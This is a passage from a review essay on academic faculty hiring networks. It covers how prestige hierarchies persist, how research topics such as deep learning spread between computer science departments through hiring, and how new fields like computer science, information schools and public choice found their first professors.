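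The estimate of *b*₁ for mathematics was 1.28, slightly below the threshold of 1.36, which seems to imply that equality would be stable. The model also has a range below the threshold in which a field stays equal or unequal depending on how it started, so an existing hierarchy can persist. In contrast, the faculty production rule of Lee and colleagues led to the same inequality from both starts. The threshold is only approximate, so the gap between 1.28 and 1.36 is too small to rely on.

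In a small field with a quarter as many hires per university, the threshold doubles to about 2.7. If departments had the same preference for prestige as in mathematics, equality would be more secure, because they would have so few placements on which to build a reputation. This holds only if departments judge one another by placements within the field, and departments in a new field are likely to bring reputations from older ones.

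### Movement over one generation

To find out how easily universities change places in the ranking, Lee and colleagues let the simulations settle and then simulated as many further hires as the field had professors. They call this one turnover of the faculty. Because the program picks each retiree at random, about 37 percent of posts never change hands while others do so several times, so the result somewhat overstates how stable the ranking is.

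With the faculty production rule, about 20 percent of business schools moved from one fifth of the ranking to another, nearly always an adjacent one. Of the business schools in the top fifth at the end, 93 percent had begun there and 7 percent had risen from the fifth below. The share that had risen was 12 percent in computer science and 8 percent in history. That amounts to one or two business schools, about five computer science departments and two or three history departments in a generation. Of the business schools in the bottom fifth, 82 percent stayed there. The middle fifth changed more, with newcomers making up 20 to 30 percent of it in business and as much as half in the other two fields.

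Lee and colleagues conclude that an established hierarchy is unlikely to change within a professor's career unless universities pursue a deliberate, sustained strategy. Their simulations can't test such a strategy, because no simulated university follows one.

### What a new field might inherit

Universities that rank high in one field usually rank high in others, so they may not start out equal in a new field. Wapman and colleagues calculated the correlations between universities' ranks in different fields and found that about 99 percent were positive and nearly half were above 0.7. The correlations are particularly strong within engineering, within mathematics and computing, and within the humanities. A field that grows out of computer science could therefore begin with a similar ranking of universities.

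Even with a correlation of 0.7, a university's rank can differ considerably between fields. If ranks in two fields followed a bell curve and had this correlation, a little under half of the universities in the top tenth of one field would also be in the top tenth of the other. The remaining places could go to universities that were strong in the new subject but less prominent in the old one.

How long such an inheritance lasts depends on its cause, which Wapman and colleagues did not identify. They mention the status of the university's name and the resources of elite universities as possible causes. A name would help a new department from its first day, while money would help only if the university spent some of it on the new subject. A less famous university with a large donation could do the same.

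The simulations also exclude much of what happens when a field is new. The number of departments and the size of each never change, all departments follow the same rule, and nobody turns down an offer. In a summary for BioMed Central, Lee and colleagues add that the models omit the characteristics of individual professors and their environments. These simplifications are reasonable for history, where most departments are old, but they remove the main ways the ranking could change in a field whose departments do not exist yet.

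The faculty production rule can give unrealistic results for a newcomer. Suppose a computer science department opens with no placements, and the field follows this rule with 2 percent of hires made at random. The chance that one of the department's graduates fills a given vacancy is 0.02 / 205, or about one in 10,000. The field makes about 5,000 hires in each faculty generation, so the department would wait roughly two generations for its first placement, whereas real departments have done much better.

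Expanding a university system does not necessarily loosen its hierarchy, however. China began granting doctorates in 1983 and has greatly expanded its doctoral training since. Yet over the three decades that Tian and colleagues studied, it became harder for Chinese graduates to get a post at a university more prestigious than their own. Competition from candidates who trained abroad may explain part of this.

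### Departments that rose

The political science department at the University of Rochester is a well-documented exception. It was in decline in the late 1950s, and no student choosing a major in 1957 picked political science. *William Harrison Riker*, a memoir by Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle for the National Academy of Sciences, describes the department's rise after Riker became chair in 1962. It had no national rank when he arrived. A rating published in 1970 ranked it fourteenth, although it had never had more than 13 professors in those years. About a decade later it was in the top ten and placed its students at the most prestigious universities.

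Riker wanted to turn political science into a mathematical discipline based on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Rochester hired him and agreed to give him the money and freedom to build a department around this idea. He introduced 14 new courses and designed a PhD that required statistics and formal analysis, while other programs concentrated on the existing literature. Rochester's graduates therefore had skills that few other departments taught. Rochester also helped to build similar groups at Caltech, Washington University and Carnegie Mellon, so more departments soon valued those skills.

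Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle knew Riker well, and Shepsle had been a student in the program, so a favorable account is to be expected. Damiani (2022), in *Setting the stage for disciplinary transformations*, used university archives as well as interviews, and found more causes than one man's vision:

- **Money.** A donation from Joseph Wilson, the owner of Xerox, had made Rochester one of the richest research universities in the country in the 1950s.
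- **A strong neighbor.** The university had hired the economist Lionel McKenzie five years before Riker, also to build a department almost from nothing. McKenzie's success helped to persuade Riker to come, and the two departments shared a building.
- **No opposition.** Riker sent his six colleagues a proposal for the new PhD and expected a long discussion, but they agreed immediately.
- **Luck in hiring.** One of the first people he recruited was Gerald Kramer, a political scientist who could teach statistics. Riker later called it "pure luck" that he had found him.

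The same university tried a similar plan in law, but money and a distinctive idea were evidently not enough. In 1968 it hired Henry Manne, a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, to start a law school. The plans had collapsed by the fall of 1973, and Manne left for Miami.

Georgia Tech's mathematics department is another example, from hiring data. *Eigenvector-Based Centrality Measures for Temporal Networks* (2015) tracks 227 American universities using the placements of mathematicians who earned doctorates between 1946 and 2010. MIT, Berkeley, Stanford and Princeton had the highest average centrality scores, and their positions changed relatively little. Georgia Tech rose substantially between 1965 and 1985, while the City University of New York fell. Georgia Tech's department had shifted from mainly teaching to doing much more research, and it began to restructure its doctoral program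 in the late 1970s.

The rise in the data starts more than ten years before the new doctoral program, so the program can't be the whole explanation. Some of the early rise may be an artifact of the method, which smooths each university's score across neighboring years and can make a later improvement appear to start earlier than it did.

Both departments changed what they taught their doctoral students, and Rochester did so in a subject where the leading departments were not yet strong. A funder should still be careful about copying them. Historians write about departments that rose, and much less often about those that hired an ambitious chair and redesigned the PhD but did not rise. Without a count of those attempts, nobody can say how often the strategy works.

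## Following a research topic from one department to another through hiring

Other departments that hired Rochester's graduates gained people who could teach Riker's methods. Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact, spread similarly, as universities hired a small group of postdocs from one institution. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, investigated whether topics in computer science also spread through hiring. They measured how five real topics reached new departments, then simulated how far an imaginary idea would travel along the hiring network. The measurements support a moderate role for hiring, while the claim that prestigious universities have a large advantage in spreading their ideas is based on the simulation.

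### New hires and existing staff

The measurements use the 2011–2012 list of 5,032 computer science professors. For 2,583 of them, Morgan and colleagues knew both the doctoral university and the first assistant professorship. They matched this group to 200,476 papers in DBLP, an online index of computer science publications.

The team chose five topics with distinctive vocabularies: deep learning (neural networks with many layers), topic modeling (software that sorts documents by theme), incremental computing (programs that update a result when the data change, instead of recomputing it from scratch), quantum computing, and mechanism design (designing rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested people reach a good outcome). At least two experts on each topic supplied between 7 and 56 keywords. The team searched the paper titles for these words and checked the matches by hand.

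A department adopts a topic when one of its professors first publishes on it. Morgan and colleagues attribute the adoption to hiring if it meets three conditions:

- Nobody in the department had published on the topic before the new professor arrived.
- The new professor had published on it before arriving, or did so within two years.
- The new professor continued to publish on it.

The two-year allowance is there because papers can take years to appear. Suppose a department hires someone in 2004 who published on quantum computing in 2002 and publishes on it again in 2007. The topic came to the department through hiring if no colleague had worked on it before 2004, but if a colleague had published on it in 2003, the existing staff took it up themselves.

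Morgan and colleagues found 241 adoptions, and each topic reached between 11 and 58 percent of departments. Hiring accounted for 88 of the adoptions (37 percent) and existing staff for the other 153. In 81 percent of the adoptions through hiring, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one.

That 81 percent is about what ordinary hiring would produce. In computer science, 12 percent of placements move up the hierarchy. About 8 percent are self-hires, according to Morgan's later talk *Faculty hiring, social class, and epistemic inequality*, and the remaining 80 percent move down. Topics therefore moved down the hierarchy about as often as people did, so the figure gives no reason to think that hiring committees preferred topics from prestigious universities.

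### Shuffling the titles

Some adoptions would look like the result of hiring even if new professors brought nothing with them. A newcomer might just happen to be the first person in the department to publish on a topic. To find out how often this would occur, Morgan and colleagues used a permutation test, with a null model that shuffles the paper titles:

1. They kept the years in which each professor published.
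2. They replaced the title of every paper with one drawn at random from the full list, using each title only once.
3. They applied the same rules to the shuffled records and calculated the share of adoptions that appeared to come through hiring.
4. They repeated this many times and checked how often the shuffled share was as high as the real one.

| Topic | Papers | Share through hiring | Share in shuffled data |
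|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 122 | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computing | 71 | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modeling | 217 | 35% | 23% |
| Deep learning | 1,116 | 35% | 34% |
| Quantum computing | 167 | 32% | 22% |

Chance would produce a share as high as the real one only about 1 time in 100 for four of the topics, but about 1 time in 3 for deep learning. The shuffled shares also show that the 37 percent overstates how much hiring contributes. In quantum computing, for example, the real share is only 10 percentage points above what the rules would produce if nobody carried the topic between departments.

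Morgan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the deep learning result. Their data are incomplete, so they may have missed some adoptions through hiring. Deep learning may be less specialized or less well defined than the other topics. It may also have been such a good or popular idea that existing staff everywhere took it up quickly.

The popularity explanation doesn't fit the table well. If existing staff had adopted deep learning unusually often, its share through hiring should be low, but it is the same as for topic modeling and higher than for quantum computing. Deep learning differs from the other topics in its high share in the shuffled data, probably because it has five times as many papers as any other topic. When so many titles are shuffled, more newcomers will by chance have written on the topic around the time they arrived, so a real effect of hiring is harder to detect. The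 list of professors also dates from 2011–2012, just before deep learning took over much of AI research, so it misses everyone hired during the boom. The result is therefore weak evidence that popular topics spread without hiring.

Morgan and colleagues consider their count of adoptions through hiring conservative, because a title search will miss some papers that newcomers wrote before they arrived. But it can also miss an earlier paper by someone already in the department, which makes a new hire appear to have brought a topic that existing staff had taken up. The publication data cover only about half of the listed professors and nobody who had left by 2011. The true share could be higher or lower than 37 percent.

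All five topics also became well known, so the study can't show how often a new professor brings a subject that disappears when they leave or never spreads beyond one department.

### Who influences whom

A new professor can bring a topic to a department that was already interested in it. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* compared new hires with 193,979 existing professors in the same departments and subfields, and found that top universities favor people whose research fits that of their existing staff. A department might hire a quantum computing specialist because its theorists were already interested in the subject. Under Morgan and colleagues' rules, the adoption would still be attributed to hiring if none of the theorists had published on it.

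Departments also influence the people they hire. For *Gender and the influence of research environment in topic selection* (2024), Danús, Davis and colleagues obtained lists of everyone offered an assistant professorship by three American chemical engineering departments between 2007 and 2017. Those who declined are a useful comparison group because the departments had wanted them too and their research had been about equally close to the departments' topics. Of those who accepted, 60 percent later moved closer to the department's topics, compared with 32 percent of those who declined. The researchers excluded papers written with new colleagues, so those papers can't explain the difference. Three departments in one field are a small sample, but the result suggests that some new professors drop the subject they brought with them.

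A department's research can also change when its existing staff switch topics. In *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics*, Schlenker (2020) tracked the subfields of mathematics through 247,677 articles published from 1984 to 2016. Probability theory, for example, was almost absent from a group of mostly Ivy League universities at the start of this period but important there by the end. Recruitment alone did not explain such large shifts. Many mathematicians had changed subfields, and those at highly ranked universities did so more often than those at lower-ranked ones. If computer science is similar, leading departments may get many of their new topics from people they already employ, while other departments depend more on hiring.

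### Simulating an idea on the hiring network

The simulation treats an idea like an infection that spreads along the arrows of the hiring network:

1. One university starts with the idea.
2. Each university that has just adopted the idea gets one chance to pass it along each of its arrows. Every chance succeeds with probability *p*, which represents the quality of the idea.
3. Universities that receive the idea adopt it permanently and get their own chances in the next round.
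4. The simulation stops when a round produces no new adoptions.

In the ten-professor network, A trained four of B's professors, so an idea that starts at A has four chances to reach B directly. If *p* is 0.1, at least one of them succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. The idea could also reach C directly or through B. Adding up all the routes gives the average number of other universities that an idea reaches:

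| Idea starts at | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.90 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A low-quality idea spreads twice as far from A as from B. For a high-quality idea, the gap nearly disappears. No idea spreads from C, however good, because none of C's graduates work at the other universities.

Morgan and colleagues found similar patterns when they ran the simulation many times from every department in the real computer science network. The best ideas spread widely from most starting points, although those from the least prestigious universities were still unlikely to reach the whole network. The starting point mattered most for weak ideas, which spread further and circulated for longer if they came from a prestigious university. In the later talk, Morgan also showed the simulation for business and history, and warned that academia may be losing medium-quality ideas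 that start at less prestigious universities.

In the simulation, famous universities have an advantage only because they have many graduates in well-connected departments. No department prefers ideas because they come from a famous university. Much of the advantage therefore comes from size, and a large doctoral program would have that part of it even if its name did not impress other departments.

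A second version adds random jumps, which stand for conferences, journals, social media and other ways ideas spread without a hire. Each university that adopts the idea has a probability *q* of passing it to one randomly chosen university that it cannot reach through the arrows. With *p* fixed at 0.1, the jumps modestly helped ideas from the least prestigious universities but made little difference to ideas from the top. Most of the gap remained even when *q* was very high.

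This is a weak test of the other channels, because each university gets at most one jump, whereas a paper posted online can reach every department in the field on the same day. The test therefore doesn't show that such channels are too weak to offset the advantage of prestigious universities.

The simulation also sends an idea along arrows that already exist, some of which represent people hired in the 1970s, whereas the measured adoptions happened when a new professor arrived. The simulation is realistic only if professors keep picking up ideas from the university that trained them, or if future hiring follows the same pattern as past hiring. Both are plausible, but the 241 adoptions are not evidence for the first.

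### Trading prestige for quality

Morgan and colleagues then asked how much better an idea from a less prestigious university has to be to spread as far as one from the top. They divided the universities into tenths by prestige and found a formula that fits the simulated results for all of them:

*p*\* = −*p* / log(1 − *d*)

*d* is the tenth of the prestige ranking in which the idea starts, from 0.1 for the most prestigious to 1 for the least, and log is the natural logarithm. Ideas with the same *p*\* reach about the same share of universities.

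For an idea from the top tenth with *p* = 0.02, *p*\* is 0.02 / 0.105, or about 0.19. An idea from the fifth tenth needs the same *p*\*. Since −log(1 − 0.5) is 0.693, its *p* has to be 0.19 × 0.693, or about 0.13. The table shows the quality that an idea from each tenth needs to match a weak idea and a somewhat better one from the top:

| Where the idea starts | To match *p* = 0.02 from the top tenth | To match *p* = 0.05 from the top tenth |
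|---|---|---|
| Third tenth | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Fifth tenth | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Seventh tenth | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Ninth tenth | 0.44 | 1.09 (impossible) |
| Last tenth | No value is enough | No value is enough |

The formula fails at the bottom of the hierarchy. A probability can't exceed 1, so an idea from the ninth tenth cannot match one from the top tenth whose *p* is above about 0.046. For the last tenth, log(1 − *d*) is log 0, or minus infinity, which makes *p*\* zero whatever the quality of the idea. The formula therefore predicts that no idea from these universities ever spreads, but the simulations support only the weaker claim that such ideas seldom reach everyone.

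The formula also treats the roughly 20 departments in each tenth as equals, even though the top tenth of computer science includes both Stanford and departments that place far fewer graduates.

Nobody has measured *p* for a real idea, and there is no reason to think that doubling a paper's quality doubles the chance that another department takes it up. The table therefore doesn't show that a researcher in the ninth tenth has to do work 22 times as good as a researcher at the top.

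### Better ideas and other routes

In the simulation, good ideas are equally likely to start anywhere. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that if prestigious universities tend to produce better ideas, some of their real influence comes from the quality of those ideas rather than from the universities' position in the network. That seems likely to some extent, since these universities have far more funded students and postdocs per professor.

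Morgan and colleagues also note that the simulated advantage could be a lower bound on the real one, because readers may think more highly of an idea that comes from a famous place. However, this holds only if the rest of the model is right, and the narrow limit on jumps probably makes the simulated advantage too large.

Research topics can also spread through conferences, without a hire. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, studied 25 computer science conferences whose attendees used an app to mark papers that interested them. Sometimes two papers a person had marked were presented at the same time, so the person could not see both talks, though both papers were available online. Being able to see a talk raised a person's chance of citing the paper within two years by 1.5 percentage points, from about 2.4 percent. The chance of citing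 unmarked papers in the same session rose by 0.5 points.

Both effects came from papers close to the attendee's earlier work, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no clear effect for distant papers. Conferences may therefore spread a topic well among people who already work on something similar, but a department with nobody near the topic may still have to hire someone to bring it in. Citing a paper is also a much smaller step than starting to publish on a new topic.

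Anyone can read a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, but papers from well-known universities still have an advantage. Rastogi (2022) compared the visibility of papers, roughly the share of potential readers who had come across them. At ICML, a machine learning conference, visibility was about 11 percent for papers from the ten highest-ranked institutions and 7 percent for the rest. At EC, a conference on economics and computation, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The gap of 4 points at each conference is far smaller than the differences in the simulation. Still, the simulation's random jumps treat every university alike, so they make this route look more equal than it is.

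Professors who change universities can also bring research topics with them, but the 2018 network omits these moves. Many mid-career moves are to more prestigious universities, so they could spread ideas up the hierarchy, against the usual direction of hiring. Yan and Ni found that the novelty of professors' papers barely changed after a move, as we would expect if professors continued their existing research, but the study did not track individual topics.

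Hiring may also keep ideas from spreading between departments. *Where are GIScience Faculty Hired from?* cites the division in economics between "freshwater" departments such as Chicago, which emphasize efficient markets, and "saltwater" departments such as Harvard, which see more need for government intervention. This division has long been stable. If departments in each group prefer graduates who share their views, hiring would help keep the two schools of thought apart, even though economists on both sides can read the same journals.

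### Adding links between co-authors

Barnes and colleagues used their census of American computer science to map who writes papers with whom. Their network connects 5,348 professors through 35,551 pairs of co-authors. They measured how central each professor is by closeness, the number of other people in the network divided by the total steps needed to reach them all. In a network of five people, someone who has written with two of the others and is two steps from the remaining two has a closeness of 4 / (1 + 1 + 2 + 2), or 0.67.

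Professors at prestigious universities are much more central. Barnes and colleagues report an *R*² of −0.81 between a university's rank and the average closeness of its professors. An ordinary *R*² for a fitted line cannot be negative, so the number is probably the correlation, in which case rank would account for about two-thirds of the variation between universities. Individual professors vary more than these averages do, so rank predicts any one person's position less accurately.

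An idea that spreads through co-authors would therefore also have a head start at a prestigious university, so collaboration does not make up for unequal hiring. This supports what Morgan and colleagues suspected, that other channels favor the same universities, although Barnes and colleagues mapped collaborations and did not follow any topic through them.

They also simulated a way to change the pattern by giving selected professors from racial minorities at lower-ranked universities one new co-author each, chosen at random from the top ten or top twenty universities. In practice, this could be a fellowship that pays someone to spend a semester in another research group. Closeness rose for everyone who gained a co-author this way, and most for those at the lowest-ranked universities.

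A new link can only shorten the paths between people, so the rise in everyone's closeness is not evidence that the program would work. The useful result is that links added between random pairs of professors helped much less. The simulation assumes that every partnership leads to a paper, but a real visit could produce several new co-authors, so Barnes and colleagues think they have underestimated the benefit.

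In a second experiment, the researchers added links during people's doctoral studies and estimated the effect on their later jobs. Among the 2,041 professors used for the estimate, who had all started publishing in 2010 or later, the rank of the doctoral university was more than twice as important as closeness in predicting the rank of the current employer. For graduates of the lowest-ranked universities, one added link improved the employer's predicted rank by 4.4 places.

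That is a small gain in a ranking of more than 150 departments, and it may not be a gain at all. The prediction assumes that closeness itself helps people get better jobs, but strong students may attract both well-connected co-authors and better offers. The data also include only people who became professors, as in the earlier studies of first appointments. Barnes and colleagues make no causal claim and recommend trying such a fellowship. A funder that chose fellows by lottery from qualified applicants could compare their careers with those of the applicants who didn't get a place, and check whether the fellows' research topics reached the host departments.

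## Who staffed earlier fields when they were new

A new field has no graduates of its own, so departments must hire its first professors from older disciplines or from outside universities. Studies of hiring networks rarely cover this stage because researchers generally map a field only once it has enough departments to compare. Histories of particular fields provide some of the missing information, and sociologists have used them to explain why some groups of researchers get their own departments.

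### Status and job openings

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare a new field to a social movement, in which a group organizes to pursue a research program that its colleagues resist. They looked at movements that failed as well as ones that succeeded, and proposed four conditions:

- A movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are dissatisfied with the main ideas in their field.
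- It is more likely to succeed if its members can get jobs, funding and prestige.
- It also needs places where members spend a lot of time with potential recruits, such as laboratories, graduate departments and conferences.
- Its members have to present their ideas in a way that fits what other people in the field already care about.

Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel about the theory in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, asked who could use such research. Frickel suggested scientists who want to change their field. He said that new ideas are necessary, but that the ones that succeed have champions who build alliances. He considered the theory unfinished as a guide to doing this.

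Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that the four conditions are generalizations about what helps a movement and explain little about how particular institutions produced a particular change. The second condition is hard to disprove, since jobs and money help almost any project. The first is easier to disprove because it implies that new fields usually start near the top of the academic hierarchy.

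In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) use the academic job market to explain why experimental psychology became a discipline in Germany in the late nineteenth century, although people in several countries had studied psychological questions for decades. Physiology had high scientific standing, but recently appointed professors held most of its German chairs, so few would soon fall vacant. Philosophy had more openings but less scientific prestige. A physiologist could therefore get a chair by moving into philosophy, and keep his scientific standing by taking laboratory methods with him. Ben-David and Collins call this "role hybridization."

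The main example is Wilhelm Wundt, who spent years at Heidelberg without getting a chair in physiology. He took a chair in philosophy at Zurich in 1874 and another at Leipzig in 1875, where his laboratory trained many of the first German and American psychologists. Philosophers did not always welcome such newcomers, and in 1913 more than 100 of them signed a statement against giving philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. Wundt himself, who did the most to create the new discipline, opposed separating it from philosophy.

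The two theories differ on who takes the first risk. Frickel and Gross expect it to be someone secure enough to withstand a fight, while Ben-David and Collins expect it to be someone whose own discipline has no openings.

### Computer science

Purdue University opened the first computer science department in the United States in 1962, according to Rice and Rosen's *History of the Department*. Four of its early professors had doctorates in mathematics and had worked outside universities. Samuel Conte, the first head, earned his doctorate at Michigan and came from the aerospace industry. Saul Rosen earned his at Pennsylvania and had worked for the computer maker Philco. Walter Gautschi earned his at Basel and came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and John Rice earned his at Caltech and came from General Motors.

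Purdue University's computer science department started its doctoral program in its first year. The university's *Milestones and Principal Events from 1962-1996* lists the first two doctorates in 1966, ten regular professors by 1968 and twenty by 1972. Even if both of the first graduates had stayed, they would have filled only a fifth of the posts in 1968. Other universities were also opening departments, so the field kept hiring mathematicians and engineers long after it began awarding its own degrees. In recent data, 28 percent of computer science professors trained in another field.

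Much of the growth in computer science came from demand for teaching. *Computer Sciences at Purdue University 1962 to 2000* (Rice and Rosen 2002) traces both of the department's periods of crisis to national surges in the number of undergraduates majoring in the subject. This fits Ben-David and Collins's account better than Frickel and Gross's, since universities needed people to teach computing and hired mathematicians who could do it.

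Some founders of computer science departments had high status. George Forsythe, who built Stanford's department, was president of the main American computing society when the department opened in 1965. He was a mathematician, as was John McCarthy, whom Stanford had hired from MIT. At Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon, the founders included Alan Perlis, another mathematician, and Herbert Simon, a political scientist already well known for his work on organizations.

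Computer science developed the usual steep hierarchy, but opening first did not secure the lead. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon are now at or near the top of most rankings, while Purdue, which opened the first department, is usually outside the top ten. Money probably mattered more. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for large computing projects at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie in the 1960s. MIT and Stanford would have been strong candidates to lead the field anyway, but Carnegie was not then a leading research university across most subjects, so its rise is harder to explain by general reputation.

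### Information schools

Information schools study how people use information and technology. *The State and Evolution of U.S. iSchools*, by Zuo, Zhao and Eichmann, reports that the schools' own organization dates their start to 1988, when schools at Pittsburgh, Syracuse and Drexel formed a group. Many members had been library schools and already had buildings, students and tenured professors, so the new field began largely by widening old departments. Schools from outside library science, such as those at Penn State and Georgia Tech, joined later.

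Wiggins, McQuaid and Adamic, in *Community Identity*, looked up the 674 doctorates of professors at these schools in January 2007. About 43 percent were in computer and information sciences and 14 percent in library science. They put the share from all other fields at 47 percent, but the three shares then add up to 104 percent, so the correct figure is probably closer to 43.

Penn State's school was too new to have any of its own graduates on the faculty, yet nearly 15 percent of its professors had a Penn State doctorate. They had come from other departments. In an old field, a self-hire usually suggests that a department prefers its own students, but here it may only mean that the new school recruited across campus. Recruiting locally was still a choice, since the University of Washington's school was equally short of its own graduates and had no self-hires.

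Wiggins and colleagues also compared the information schools with 29 leading computer science departments. The 18 information schools (counting Indiana's two as one) had hired from 134 universities outside the group, or 7.4 per school, while the computer science departments had hired from 94, or 3.2 each. Departments in the two groups were about the same size, so size doesn't explain the gap. But the larger group's figure is lower partly because each department added to a sample contributes fewer new universities than the last. The computer science departments were also the highest-ranked in their field, and such departments tend to recruit from fewer universities, however old the field is.

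They also found that information schools with more varied sources of faculty had better U.S. News ratings, while the opposite was true in computer science. A new school would be unwise to plan its hiring around this, because the result for information schools rests on 11 schools and a four-variable model, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

Zuo and colleagues later collected the backgrounds of 703 professors at 27 American information schools. A comparison of senior and junior staff gives a rough idea of how quickly the field began to train its successors:

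| Field of doctorate | Associate and full professors | Assistant professors |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 29.6% | 31.3% |
| Information | 15.5% | 26.9% |
| Library science | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Management and policy | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| All others | 31.2% | 19.4% |

About 25 years after the field's official start, programs in information had trained roughly a quarter of its newest professors. Zuo and colleagues conclude that information schools are moving away from computer science. The decline in papers on algorithms and programming languages supports this, but the hiring figures do not, because computing trained a slightly larger share of the junior faculty than of the senior faculty. Information graduates mainly replaced people trained in the humanities, the social sciences and other more distant fields.

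Library science, the older neighboring field, depends much less on professors trained in other disciplines. *Understanding the evolving academic landscape of library and information science* (2016) reports that 60 percent of the 642 library and information science professors in its sample had doctorates in the subject.

The best evidence on the hierarchy also comes from this wider group. *Examining academic ranking and inequality in library and information science* (Zhu and Yan, 2017) covers 643 professors at 44 American schools. Of their placements, 68 percent ran down the ranking and 22 percent ran up. In other American fields the upward share is between 5 and 23 percent, so this hierarchy is among the less steep. The Gini coefficient, 0.53, is also lower than in any engineering field, though Zhu and Yan appear to have counted only the 30 schools with doctoral programs, which would lower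 it. Library schools have awarded doctorates since the 1920s, so the field's youth can't be the whole reason for its shallow hierarchy.

### Geographic information science

The geographer Michael Goodchild coined the term "geographical information science" in 1991 for research on the methods behind digital maps and spatial data. The people doing this work already had posts in geography, surveying and related departments. In 1988 the National Science Foundation had funded a national center for it at three universities: Maine, Buffalo and Santa Barbara, where Goodchild worked. None of the three was among the country's most prestigious universities, several of which, including Harvard, no longer had a geography department.

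*Where are GIScience Faculty Hired from?* covers 946 tenure-track professors at 384 universities in 27 countries. Volunteers compiled the data from a guide to about 2,065 professors in geography and related subjects. They kept people who had published research that advances the field's methods and dropped those who only use its software. A stricter or looser test for who belongs to the field could change the ranking of universities, and the guide covers non-Western countries less well.

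The five largest producers trained 15.4 percent of the 946 professors of geographic information science. The top five programs trained 32 percent of American sociologists and 39 percent of American historians, and the study concludes that hiring in geographic information science is relatively decentralized. But the figures for sociology and history cover only the United States, while the 15.4 percent is a worldwide figure. Most countries hire mainly their own graduates in geographic information science (88 percent of the professors in the United States trained there, and 79 percent of those in China), which makes it hard for any university to train a large share of the world's professors in the field. Wuhan University trained about 52 of the 946. If all of them worked in China, they would make up a fifth of the field's professors there.

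Geographic information science looks much less flat by another measure in the study, with the top quarter of universities placing 70.4 percent of the professors. That is just below the 71 to 86 percent that the top quarter trained in American business, computer science and history. The field has probably developed much of the usual concentration, but with different universities in the lead.

Wuhan's position comes from an older, specialized university of surveying and mapping that it absorbed in 2000, along with a large body of experts. Santa Barbara leads the American universities with 2.43 percent of the professors, which fits the idea that hosting the national center helped. Ohio State did not host the center but has 2.33 percent, only one professor fewer, so a university could become a major producer without the grant.

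### Public choice in Virginia

Public choice uses economics to study politics, for example by assuming that voters and officials pursue their own interests. James Buchanan and Warren Nutter started a center for political economy at the University of Virginia in 1957, when the university was not leading in economics. Gordon Tullock, a lawyer and former diplomat with almost no formal training in economics, came the next year on a temporary fellowship. He and Buchanan published *The Calculus of Consent*, the field's best-known book, in 1962.

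The founders had trained in leading departments but worked outside them. Buchanan and Nutter had doctorates in economics from Chicago, and Tullock had a Chicago law degree. William Riker likewise had a Harvard doctorate and was teaching at Lawrence College, a small college in Wisconsin, when Rochester hired him to rebuild political science. Both cases count against a strict reading of Frickel and Gross. Buchanan and Riker were dissatisfied scholars with excellent credentials, but they had ordinary jobs and were not among the most eminent people in their disciplines when they began.

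Virginia trained successors quickly. Charles Plott, Richard Wagner, Mark Pauly and Robert Tollison all earned doctorates there between 1965 and 1969 and became professors. Plott eventually moved to Caltech, where Riker's graduates were also finding jobs, so the ideas reached a prestigious university through people trained at less prestigious ones.

The center did not last. The university repeatedly refused to promote Tullock, who left in 1967, and Buchanan followed in 1968. They regrouped at Virginia Polytechnic Institute and moved to George Mason University in 1983, three years before Buchanan won the Nobel Prize in economics. By then the field had its own society and journal, so its members could keep in touch wherever they worked. A group that depended more on a single university might not have survived leaving it.

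No one seems to have mapped a hiring network for public choice comparable to those for information schools. Mapping one is hard because most public choice researchers work in ordinary economics and political science departments.

### Temporary posts and Feynman diagrams

Feynman diagrams spread through physicists who did not yet have permanent jobs. Richard Feynman presented the diagrams to a small meeting in 1948, and most of the physicists there could not follow them. Freeman Dyson, who had talked with Feynman at length, worked out rules for using them while he was a visitor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he taught the method to the other young theorists there. When their one- or two-year appointments ended, they took university jobs elsewhere and taught the diagrams to their own students. The historian David Kaiser traced this process in *Drawing Theories Apart*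 (2005).

The Institute could reach many departments with few posts because its visitors kept leaving. If a department had given the same number of people tenure, the skill would have stayed there for decades. Personal contact also seems to have helped the diagrams spread faster than they would have through published papers alone. Soviet physicists could read Dyson's articles but had little contact with his circle, and they took up the diagrams later, though this may be partly because they had their own approaches to the same problems.

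Physics departments already existed, however, and wanted to hire good theorists regardless of their methods. Temporary posts spread a skill in this case, but they would do less for a field whose fellows had no permanent jobs to move into.

### Comparing the cases

| Field | Standing of the founders | Background of the first professors | Later hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Mixed | Mostly mathematics, often with time in industry | Steep, with some new leaders |
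| Information schools | Known mainly within library science | Library science, computing and many others | Fairly shallow, in the wider library field |
| Geographic information science | Established geographers, mostly outside elite universities | Geography and surveying | Concentrated, with unusual leaders |
| Public choice | Chicago-trained, in less prestigious posts | Economics and law | Not measured |

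All four fields took their first professors from older disciplines. The National Academies describe the same pattern more generally, with biochemistry as one example. This is nearly true by definition, since nobody can have a doctorate in a subject that no university teaches yet. Fields that failed must have started the same way, so the pattern doesn't help predict which new fields will succeed. How long a field depends on other disciplines is more informative. Computer science awarded its first doctorates within a few years, while information schools still hired most of their junior staff from other fields after 25 years.

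Some new fields had eminent founders and others did not, and counting more successful fields would not settle whether eminent founders make success more likely. Even if eight of ten successful fields had eminent founders, this would support Frickel and Gross only if such founders were less common among failed fields, which historians seldom write about.

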